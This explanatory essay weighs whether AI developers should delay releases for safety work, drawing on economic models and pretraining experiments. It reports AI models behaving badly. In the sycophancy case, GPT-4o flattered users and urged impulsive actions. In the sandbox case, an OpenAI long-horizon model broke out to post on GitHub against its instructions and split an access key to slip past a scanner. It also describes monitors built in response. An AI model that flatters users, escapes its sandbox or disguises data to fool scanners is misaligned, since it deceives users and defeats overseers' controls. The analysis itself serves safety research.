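On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

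| Check before release | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, using fixed sets of questions | Results were generally good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy |
| A/B test, comparing the new version with the old one among a small number of users | Those who tried the new version seemed to like it |
| Expert testers, who spent time talking to the model | Some said that it felt slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem |

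OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' unease and went ahead with the rollout, which finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

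Supporters of iterative deployment can reasonably say that a few days of general use exposed a fault that the formal tests had missed. However, the A/B test also involved real use, and its results were misleading. The likely reason is that OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It then judged the A/B test partly by the same ratings, on which a model trained to win approval would naturally do well.

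Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over its expert testers. That seems right, and it means this case supports early release less than it first appears to. OpenAI already had a warning sign, and if it had briefly held the release to investigate, it might have found the fault without exposing the public to it.

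OpenAI said afterwards that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the evidence was a tester's judgement rather than a number. It added sycophancy to its tests and planned an extra trial with volunteers before some releases. It also said that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Laboratory testing would not have revealed this, because it was a change in how the public used the model.

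### Faults that appeared before customers had the model

OpenAI learned its next important lesson without releasing a model to customers. In 2026 it gave staff limited access to a model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model worked in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that it often kept looking for a way around the sandbox's barriers, whereas earlier models usually stopped when they met one.

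In one exercise, staff told the model to report its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the project's instructions asked participants to submit results to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted its work on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access key to recover other systems' private solutions. The model split the key into two disguised pieces so that the scanner would not recognise it, and reassembled them later.

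OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed these behaviours. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, since each step may look harmless alone. The monitor can pause the model and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

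OpenAI presents this as support for iterative deployment, and it does support deploying a model gradually inside the company, but not selling it. The GitHub incident happened during an internal evaluation, so better testing could have found at least that fault. The improvement is hard to measure because OpenAI gave no failure rates and, as it noted, a replayed model does not always attempt the same bad action again. The lessons also did not protect every place where OpenAI ran its agents, since the attack on Hugging Face took place in the same month as the post.

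### Whether a delay also delays the learning

Economists have modelled the choice between learning about AI by waiting and learning by using it. They mostly study how fast a whole economy should adopt AI rather than when a company should release a model, but the two questions have a similar structure.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour gradual adoption. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors will be unable to stop using it. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time, at an average rate of λ per year. Each year without one is therefore mild good news, and the estimated probability μ that a disaster is coming falls according to

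dμ/d*t* = −λμ(1 − μ).

In their numerical example, μ, the probability of a disaster, starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8 per cent. The example also assumes that half of the sectors using AI could not switch back, and that annual damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to start with the least dangerous sectors and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

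If growth is 1.8 points faster, adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. A more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and faster growth puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so losing a few early years matters less. This result applies when the potential damage is large, but faster growth calls for faster adoption when the damage is small compared with what the technology produces.

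In the main model of *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), society discovers whether AI is harmful only by using it. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the rate at which society has adopted it. A government that prevents all adoption for a year therefore learns nothing in that time. Acemoglu and Lensman instead assume what Gans calls "lab learning", in which knowledge arrives with time whether or not anyone uses the technology.

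A made-up example shows why it matters whether a government can learn from using AI and reverse its decision. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, there is a 35 per cent chance that it also does damage of 3 per period, and next period's results count for 90 per cent as much as this period's. The first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05, so a government that could not learn would not adopt AI. A government that can learn and reverse its decision will continue only if AI proves harmless, which adds 0.9 × 0.65 × 1 = 0.585. The total is 0.535, so adopting is worth the risk.

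The government could instead wait one period while a laboratory looks for the harm. In Gans's framework, with these numbers, waiting is better only if the laboratory would detect a real harm more than about 92 per cent of the time. But if adoption is irreversible, the best plan that relies on use to reveal the harm starts by adopting AI at slightly under half the full rate, and its expected value is only about 0.09. Waiting is then better if the laboratory would detect a real harm more than about 21 per cent of the time.

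So the disagreement is mainly about how well a laboratory can detect harms and whether society can undo its decision. Both probably vary with the type of harm. Gans is mostly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, and Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives the replacement of workers as an example of something that is hard to assess without real use. A laboratory can more easily test whether a model gives instructions for making a weapon. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that learning from use might justify early experiments in a few sectors.

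*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in one model. It proposes a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as new information comes in. The regulator sets the cap by working out how quickly it would expand the technology itself, given what it knows. The company may go slower, which is useful because it may know about dangers that the regulator does not.

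This rule provably gives the best worst-case result, even if the regulator does not know how the company learns or exactly how far its interests differ from society's. The proof assumes that nobody can reverse an expansion. It also does not determine the cap for any actual AI model, since that depends on the risks and benefits the regulator starts with. But it gives a formal reason to prefer expansion in steps to both a fixed ban and an immediate general release.

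The model also allows for side effects that become visible only after enough time. In that case, a developer cannot learn everything quickly by giving an AI system to more people. For example, if a chatbot slowly makes some users dependent on it, a week of use by a hundred million people may reveal less than a year of use by a thousand.

Gans's objection is weak against a hold on pretraining, such as Anthropic's in 2026, because the developer can keep learning from the models it already sells. The objection is much stronger against a company that finishes a model but doesn't release it.

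### When experience is a poor guide

Learning from use works best when the developer can undo the harm. OpenAI could replace the sycophantic GPT-4o in about a day, but it could not take back advice that people had already followed. The GitHub incident is a small example of something that cannot be undone. OpenAI quickly closed the model's submission, but other participants had already seen the method and later used it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also used the method when another company tested the model on the same task. That information was harmless, but if a model published a workable method for making a dangerous virus, the developer would learn of the fault too late for the lesson to justify the harm.

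A second difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it is tested. OpenAI acknowledges that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, and Anthropic has warned investors that its models may be aware of being tested. If a model can recognise a test, a million clean trials mainly show how it behaves in tests, and the rule of three gives no useful bound on its behaviour elsewhere. This strengthens the case for watching models in real use, but that doesn't solve the problem entirely, because a model hiding a dangerous tendency might also behave well in ordinary conversations and act badly only in a rare situation where it had more to gain.

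Customer feedback is also biased, as GPT-4o's ratings showed. A developer that gave customers more of what they rated highly could make its model worse while its ratings improved. Developers learn about safety from how customers use a model only if they assign staff to study it, and those staff could otherwise be working on the product.

Finally, the next model may fail in new ways. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company initially withheld GPT-2 because it was treating early systems very cautiously, as practice for the sudden arrival of AGI. OpenAI now tries to make each system safe by learning from the last one. The long-running model shows the risk of relying too much on this approach. Its predecessors stopped when they met a barrier, so their good record was a poor guide to the behavior of a model that would keep working at one for an hour.

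### How much a limited release can teach

A developer can learn some of the same things from a limited release, with fewer people at risk. The more conversations the release produces, the rarer the failures it is likely to reveal. If a failure occurs in a conversation with probability *p*, the developer needs about 3/*p* conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (the rule of three). The table compares a trial that produces 10,000 conversations a day with a service whose 500 million users each have one conversation a week.

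| How often the failure occurs | Conversations needed | Time in the trial | Time in the large service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days | under a minute |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 days | about an hour |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | about 82 years | about 4 days |

A month-long trial of this size would therefore probably reveal any failure that happens at least once in 100,000 conversations, if the developer recognises it. Many faults worth fixing before a general release are at least that common. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues might detect failures a hundred or more times rarer if the developer already knows to look for them, although their published tests stopped at about 90,000 queries.

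The choice of participants matters as much as the number. Selected organisations, such as those that received Claude Mythos Preview, are unlikely to use a model for spam, and their staff may not ask it for advice about a failing marriage. A developer can partly make up for this by recruiting a wider range of volunteers and paying people to attack the model, but it cannot easily reproduce effects that depend on mass use. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in a short trial but changes people's behaviour once widely deployed.

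For most other faults, developers can probably learn much of what they need from a limited release. OpenAI learned about its long-running model from its own staff, and much of what it learned about misuse of GPT-3 came while there was still a waiting list. Users in its A/B test of GPT-4o did encounter the sycophantic model, but the test failed because OpenAI recorded mainly that they liked it. Longer conversations with those users, or a specific test for flattery, would probably have taught the company more than adding another million people to the trial.

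## What safety work changes when it is done before release

A developer can often do the same safety work on a model before or after releasing it. If the final model is the same either way, delaying release protects only the people who would have used the less safe version in the meantime. Delay is more useful if early work produces a model that later work cannot. Which case applies depends mostly on whether the work is part of pretraining or post-training.

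### InstructGPT, an improvement to a model already in use

Outside developers had been using GPT-3 for well over a year when OpenAI worked out how to make it follow instructions reliably. Pretraining had taught GPT-3 to predict the next words of a web page, not to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes a three-step method meant to correct this, carried out with the help of about 40 contractors.

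1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers used rankings for 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a person would prefer.
3. GPT-3 answered another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

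They called the result InstructGPT and trained it in several sizes. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

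The extra training took little compute. The last step used 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest model (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion calculations a second for a day), less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

InstructGPT gained more in usefulness than in safety. It gave about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it was no better without that request, and it showed no improvement on tests of social bias. It also wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for it.

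The training also had an alignment tax, meaning capability, money or time given up to make a model safer. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining text into the last step of training. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on one test of common sense but still did worse on translation and two tests of reading comprehension.

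InstructGPT is good evidence that late work can greatly change a model. It also depended partly on early release, because most of the prompts came from customers trying a previous version. The researchers had to ask contractors to write prompts for the first version, since people rarely gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions. A lab with no customers could start the same way, but it would have to guess what people wanted to ask.

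### GPT-4 before its launch

OpenAI did safety work on GPT-4 during the six months or so that testers had the model before its launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk tried to make the model misbehave, and OpenAI turned some of their findings into training data. One expert got an early version to explain how to make a dangerous chemical at home, but the version that OpenAI launched in March 2023 refused to.

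OpenAI also used GPT-4 to grade its own answers. Staff wrote a rubric with categories such as clear refusals, evasive refusals, safe answers and forbidden answers. GPT-4 graded answers by the rubric, and the grades became part of the reward in training. This reduced needless refusals as well as dangerous answers. An early version would not tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later one gave a health warning and then some suggestions.

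OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82 per cent less often than its previous model, GPT-3.5, and followed company policy on sensitive requests, such as those about self-harm, 29 per cent more often. On a public set of prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 per cent of the time, compared with 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5.

These figures have two weaknesses as evidence for delay. OpenAI measured them itself, partly using its own policies as the standard. They also compare two different models rather than GPT-4 before and after the safety work, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-4's greater capability. A test of whether models repeat common misconceptions is more informative, because OpenAI ran it on GPT-4 before and after post-training. GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before post-training and much better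 afterward.

GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after alignment training. But its calibration, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right, got worse. That makes the model less safe in one respect, because people need to know when to distrust an answer.

OpenAI could probably have applied the same post-training after launch, as it had with GPT-3. So the delay seems to have limited who used the early version more than it changed the final one. That is still a benefit, since the early version gave an outline of how to build a bomb when asked. OpenAI acknowledged that users could still find prompts that got around the final model's training.

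### Building good habits into pretraining

Post-training starts from a model that has already been trained on a lot of bad material. Several teams have tested whether it is better to intervene earlier, during pretraining.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained very small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In their most successful method, software scored each sentence for offensiveness and put a "good" or "bad" marker before it. The model learned from both kinds of sentence, and the researchers then prompted it with the "good" marker. The text it produced had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for text from a model that had ordinary pretraining.

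The team also gave ordinary models the markers later, during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller amount of text. Using the markers from the start worked as well or better on all three problems the team tested, which were toxicity, leaks of personal information, and badly formatted computer code. It worked much better on toxicity, even when the fine-tuning covered 1.6 billion tokens, about half the size of the pretraining set. These results call for some caution because the same software scored the training text and graded the results, so any problem it consistently missed would have made the models look better than they were.

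Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested whether models with 1.7 billion parameters would keep refusing harmful requests after further, unrelated training. They gave every model the same safety training after pretraining, and every model then refused nearly all harmful requests. Next they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and tried the harmful requests again.

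| What the model read in pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded after the maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safe text, plus harmful text rewritten to explain the dangers | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why certain things are harmful | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags inside harmful passages | 8.4% |

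When Maini and colleagues added warning tags only during fine-tuning, about 30 per cent of harmful requests succeeded. A safety test just before release would have rated all these models about equally, because the differences appeared only after further training. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and less for models that stay on the developer's own computers, since the developer can repeat the safety training after each update. The team did not test whether repeating it would have removed these differences.

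The paper is also inconsistent about helpfulness. Its introduction mentions a modest loss from needless refusals, but its results section reports no loss.

### Keeping dangerous facts out

Surprisingly, the model in the second row of that table, which was trained on only the safest text, became the least safe. Maini and colleagues think it had never learned to recognise harmful requests, so it could not respond to them properly. But removing text works much better for keeping a model from learning particular facts.

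In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They used a list of keywords to remove biology documents that could help somebody make a weapon, and in one version a small model double-checked some of the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents, many of them probably harmless, but the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

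The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, but the models still resisted relearning it. Defences added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of the best of these, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a dangerous subject. It soon failed even when the team trained the model only on Wikipedia articles, though the same training had no effect on the filtered models.

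This is the clearest case of early safety work producing a model that later work has not matched. But the protection is limited, because the attack took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips and a determined attacker could run a much longer one. The researchers think good training material would be harder to get than computing time, and note that the set they used cost its makers more than $200,000.

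A filtered model can also use dangerous facts that someone supplies, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence survived an attack that combined further training with supplied text. If the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer could make use of this weakness by keeping the dangerous material in a separate database and opening it only to trusted biologists.

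O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a precise fact appears in only a few documents, so a developer can remove it. A tendency such as rudeness, or willingness to help with a crime, needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text. A model may even need to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of experiments.

### Stories about how AI behaves

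The models in these experiments could be rude or have too much knowledge, but researchers who favour delay worry more about AI that deceives people or resists being shut down. Pretraining text contains a lot of science fiction and safety research about such AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models learn this behaviour from training on text about it.

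The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different text about AI. For two of the models, this included millions of artificial documents, about 1 per cent of their training text, in which an AI faced a serious choice and behaved either well or badly. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them bad, such as deceiving its developers or seeking power. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

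| What the model read about AI | Scenarios matching the artificial documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones, as Maini and colleagues also found. The effect lasted through post-training. After the same post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

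That comparison is somewhat unfair to post-training, whose safety examples were mostly about misuse and offensive language rather than deception. Examples aimed at the same dangers might have narrowed the gap. The scenarios were also short questions with two possible answers, given to a small model, so the results don't show how a capable model would act when working alone for days.

The most useful result for a developer planning a delay is that the artificial documents could be added late. Models that were trained on them throughout pretraining made bad choices 13.2 per cent of the time after post-training. The figure was 15.2 per cent for a model that received them only in an extra billion tokens at the end, after 550 billion tokens of ordinary training. That model was trained on about a tenth as many tokens of the documents. A developer could therefore improve an existing pretrained model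 this way without starting again.

However, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI behaved better after post-training than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned more clearly what to avoid. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general.

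### Whether the results hold up in larger models

The largest models in these pretraining experiments had about a twenty-fifth as many parameters as GPT-3, which is now very old. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that habits from pretraining become stronger as models grow, which would make early intervention more important. But frontier developers use far more post-training than these experiments did, which could remove more of the early effect.

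Attempts to build on earlier results have had mixed success. O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of a filtered model from Maini and colleagues and found that they were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes than unfiltered models. They also adapted a method from Anthropic, whose researchers had changed a model's beliefs by training it on artificial documents. O'Brien's team wrote documents containing false biology, hoping to override the dangerous facts. This gave no more protection than filtering alone, and sometimes the models did better on the dangerous questions afterwards.

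Commercial developers use some of these methods but publish little evidence of their effect. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers said they filtered pretraining data, but none gave details of what they had removed or how well the filtering worked. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes screening the training data and adding safety work in post-training. It reports major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, according to Google's own tests. Because Google changed several things at once, the improvement can't be attributed specifically to data screening or post-training.

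### What safety training costs in capability

A developer in a hurry has an obvious reason to skip safety work that makes its model worse. The issue became more pressing with reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. Researchers call a loss of this ability through safety training the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it by comparing a model's reasoning performance before safety training, J(θ₀), with its performance afterwards, J(θ):

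safety tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ) if performance falls, and zero otherwise.

If a model solved 80 per cent of a set of problems before safety training and 74 per cent afterwards, the alignment tax would be 6 percentage points.

*Safety Tax* (2025) examines models that were trained to reason and then trained to be safe. The reasoning training made them less safe, and the safety training restored their safety but reduced their reasoning ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the *Safety Tax* study used two sets of safety examples, and the set that made the model safer also did more damage to its other abilities.

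Training a model for reasoning can undo earlier safety work, which complicates the case for doing that work early. The pretraining methods of Maini and colleagues held up well after a small amount of maths training, but modern reasoning models go through long reinforcement learning, which is a much harder test.

Later work has looked for ways to lower the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, such as using safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning, or freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training. The 2025 survey concluded that the remedies it covered still left a slight tax. *SAVeR²* proposed another remedy in November 2026, so researchers evidently still did not consider the problem solved. It selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that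 a computer can check.

Safety work does not always make a model less capable. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss from filtering, and GPT-4 did as well on exams after post-training as before. Tice and colleagues reported an average loss of 2 to 4 percentage points over seven tests and called it minimal. But the model that read good examples throughout pretraining lost 11 points on each of two tests, one of school science and one of everyday physical reasoning. The team could not afford to repeat its training runs, so part of the loss may be due to chance.

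A delay can give developers time to restore abilities that a model lost in safety training, even when it does not make the model any safer. OpenAI's first version of InstructGPT got worse at several tests, and OpenAI needed further experiments to recover most of the loss. A team with no time for those experiments would have had to choose between a weaker model and a less aligned one. Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers may not adopt an alignment method that greatly reduces a model's abilities.

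### The dispute over human feedback

Safety work can also be counterproductive if it makes a model so much more useful that it speeds up the whole industry. The main example is training with human feedback, which safety researchers did much to develop and which makes models both safer and easier to sell.

Paul Christiano worked on the method between 2017 and 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* in January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is for people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, to judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people cannot always tell what an action will lead to, and because an AI might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop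 it. In his view, researchers need a working basic version before they can study and fix its failures. He did not claim that all research on human feedback was good for safety.

He also thought the method had done little to speed up AI commercially. He wrote that it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

A reader who commented on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found its argument baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The reader thought human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and accounted for most of that success. The reader estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value.

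Both sides overstated their case. InstructGPT's answers were preferred in about 73 per cent of comparisons with those of a baseline model that had only learned to imitate good answers. That is a bigger advantage than "nearly as well" suggests. But ChatGPT was also free, easy to use and built on GPT-3.5, a newer model than GPT-3. Nobody knows how popular it would have been without human feedback, and the $10 billion figure was a guess.

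A stronger defence is that somebody else would have developed training with human feedback. Another comment in the same discussion pointed out that ChatGPT was built by the team of John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who specialised in reinforcement learning, and that he would probably have found this method or an equally good one anyway. This reduces the blame safety researchers deserve for the race, but it equally reduces the credit they can claim for making chatbots safer. If product teams were going to develop the method anyway, safety researchers might have done more good by working on the problems it does not solve.

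One of those problems is that the method rewards whatever people approve of, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed. A more capable model might learn to hide its mistakes from the people who rate it.

Training models on human feedback probably brought the commercial race forward, though nobody has measured by how much. A company that delays a release to do this training is therefore spending part of that time improving its product. When the model goes on sale, the company may recover some of the revenue it lost, and some of the pressure on rivals may return.

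### Which work has to come first

The experiments suggest a rough order, though the entries for pretraining rest on small models.

| Safety work | When a developer has to do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous facts | Before pretraining | Post-training can hide the facts, but a little further training brings them back |
| Rewriting harmful text and tagging it | During pretraining | Tags added only in fine-tuning gave much weaker protection |
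| Adding examples of well-behaved AI | By the end of pretraining | Late examples worked almost as well as early ones |
| Training with human feedback | After pretraining, and again after release if necessary | It is cheap, and improves with examples of real requests |
| Expert attacks and the search for unexpected behaviour | Once there is a working model | People have to use the model to find out what it does |

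A hold on general release therefore comes too late for the first two kinds of work, unless the developer is willing to pretrain the model again. Training one of the small models in Tice and colleagues' experiments took about 20,000 chip-hours, and a frontier model takes far more. A hold on pretraining leaves time for this work, and Anthropic changed its training data during its delay in 2026. But the new model does not exist at that stage, so the developer has to study the previous one to decide what data to remove or add.

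The deadline for safety work is strictest for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer cannot recall them or make anyone install a safer version, so even work that could otherwise wait has to be finished before release.

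## Whether a month of safety research is worth more early or late

A developer that can take only one long delay has to choose between stopping now, while its models are fairly weak, and stopping later, when they are more capable and more dangerous. Some safety work, such as filtering pretraining data, has to happen at a fixed point in a model's training. But much research isn't tied to one model, and its results can protect every later model.

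A month of safety research done early can make more models safer, while a month done later has better models to study and, increasingly, AI systems to help with the work. Which is worth more depends on how much safer a month of research makes later models, and nobody has measured that.

### Work that gains most from an early start

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, set out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. Existential risks are threats of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Ord wrote about decades of work by many people, but most of his reasons also apply to a company planning a delay of a few months.

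Ord's reason for waiting is that people are bad at predicting the distant future. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may find that a different kind was the dangerous one, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

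Ord thought other kinds of work were worth more early. Finding out that a plan is wrong helps most before people have spent years on it. Training is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of other people's work later. He guessed that such work could be worth ten times as much if done early.

He also discussed serial depth, meaning that some research has stages that must be done in order. He felt least sure about this consideration, but it may matter most to a company planning a delay. Suppose researchers have to learn how a model represents its goals, then build a test based on what they learned, then use the test to compare training methods. If each stage takes four months, a company can't finish all three in six weeks by adding a hundred engineers. It would have to start a year ahead, and the delay would only help with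 the last stage.

Ord concluded that people should mostly recruit, train and improve their plans first, and leave research on specific risks for later decades. His advice depended on how far away advanced AI seemed. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. Nearsightedness, the difficulty of knowing far in advance which work will help, is a much weaker reason to wait when the system people are worried about may be only a year or two away. Ord's reasoning therefore supports more direct research now than it did in 2014.

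A reader who commented on Ord's essay thought he had undervalued early direct research. Interesting results attract people to a field better than talk about future research does, and researchers often learn which problems are real only by working on them. Ord had already accepted that some early research was useful for such reasons. The history of training with human feedback partly supports both the reader and Ord. Research on it began long before chatbots were good enough to sell, but product teams might well have developed it anyway, and Ord had said this was one way early work could be wasted.

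### Waiting for better models to study

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks the time for direct research has clearly come. He writes that pausing AI, which people have proposed since 2023, made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. Models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment would have been like learning about human psychology from bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

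According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder would have developers use the time to improve their day-to-day operations, work on alignment, test models for longer, and study interpretability, the science of what happens inside a model.

The accidents of 2026 support part of this argument. OpenAI's long-running model looked for ways around barriers that had stopped its predecessors, so researchers could hardly have studied that behaviour in the older models. But the comparison with bacteria goes too far. Training with human feedback began as research on weak models, and Amodei writes in his November essay that he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016. It is more plausible that early research was useful but less productive than research is now, and Amodei gives no figure for the difference.

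Amodei's company, Anthropic, also had an interest in a slowdown, because one that applied to everybody would tend to preserve the leader's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown.

If safety research keeps getting more productive as models improve, a developer might do better to wait even longer. Grace mentions this among the arguments she had heard against slowing AI down. If safety work is most useful just before someone builds a dangerous system, the best plan might be to get as close as possible to building one, then stop and do the work. The developer would have to recognise the right moment and stop when its most valuable product so far was nearly finished.

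Lessons from present models may also not stay useful for long. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, leaving aside their economic and social effects, but he does not think that good operations and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. If he is right, a year spent perfecting current safeguards could leave a developer poorly prepared for the models that matter most.

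### The chance that the danger comes first

Nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, and research planned for later won't help if the danger comes first. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that this uncertainty is a reason to prefer early work, all else being equal.

A simple calculation shows how strong the reason is. Suppose a late month of research achieves *q* times as much as an early one, and there is a probability *p* that the danger arrives before anyone can use the late research. Waiting is better if

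(1 − *p*)*q* > 1.

If late research is ten times as productive as early research, as Ord thought plausible in 2014, waiting is better unless the danger has at least a 90 per cent chance of arriving before the late research is done. If late research is only 20 per cent more productive, early work is better once that chance reaches about 17 per cent. The calculation leaves out the protection that early research gives to models released in the meantime, so it somewhat overstates the case for waiting.

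Amodei's forecasts suggest that *p* is not small. He worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer that shares this worry cannot wait long for better models to study.

### Gan's model of the choice

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a November 2026 working paper by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, combines most of these considerations in one mathematical model. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

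Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over this period, which takes 18 months at full speed. The lab uses 45 per cent of its compute for serving customers, 50 per cent for capability research and 5 per cent for safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months. AI also speeds up capability research, so by the end of the period the same compute advances capability ten times as fast as at the start.

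Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, with diminishing returns. If *s* is safety's share of compute, knowledge grows at

0.5 + 0.5√(*s*/0.05)

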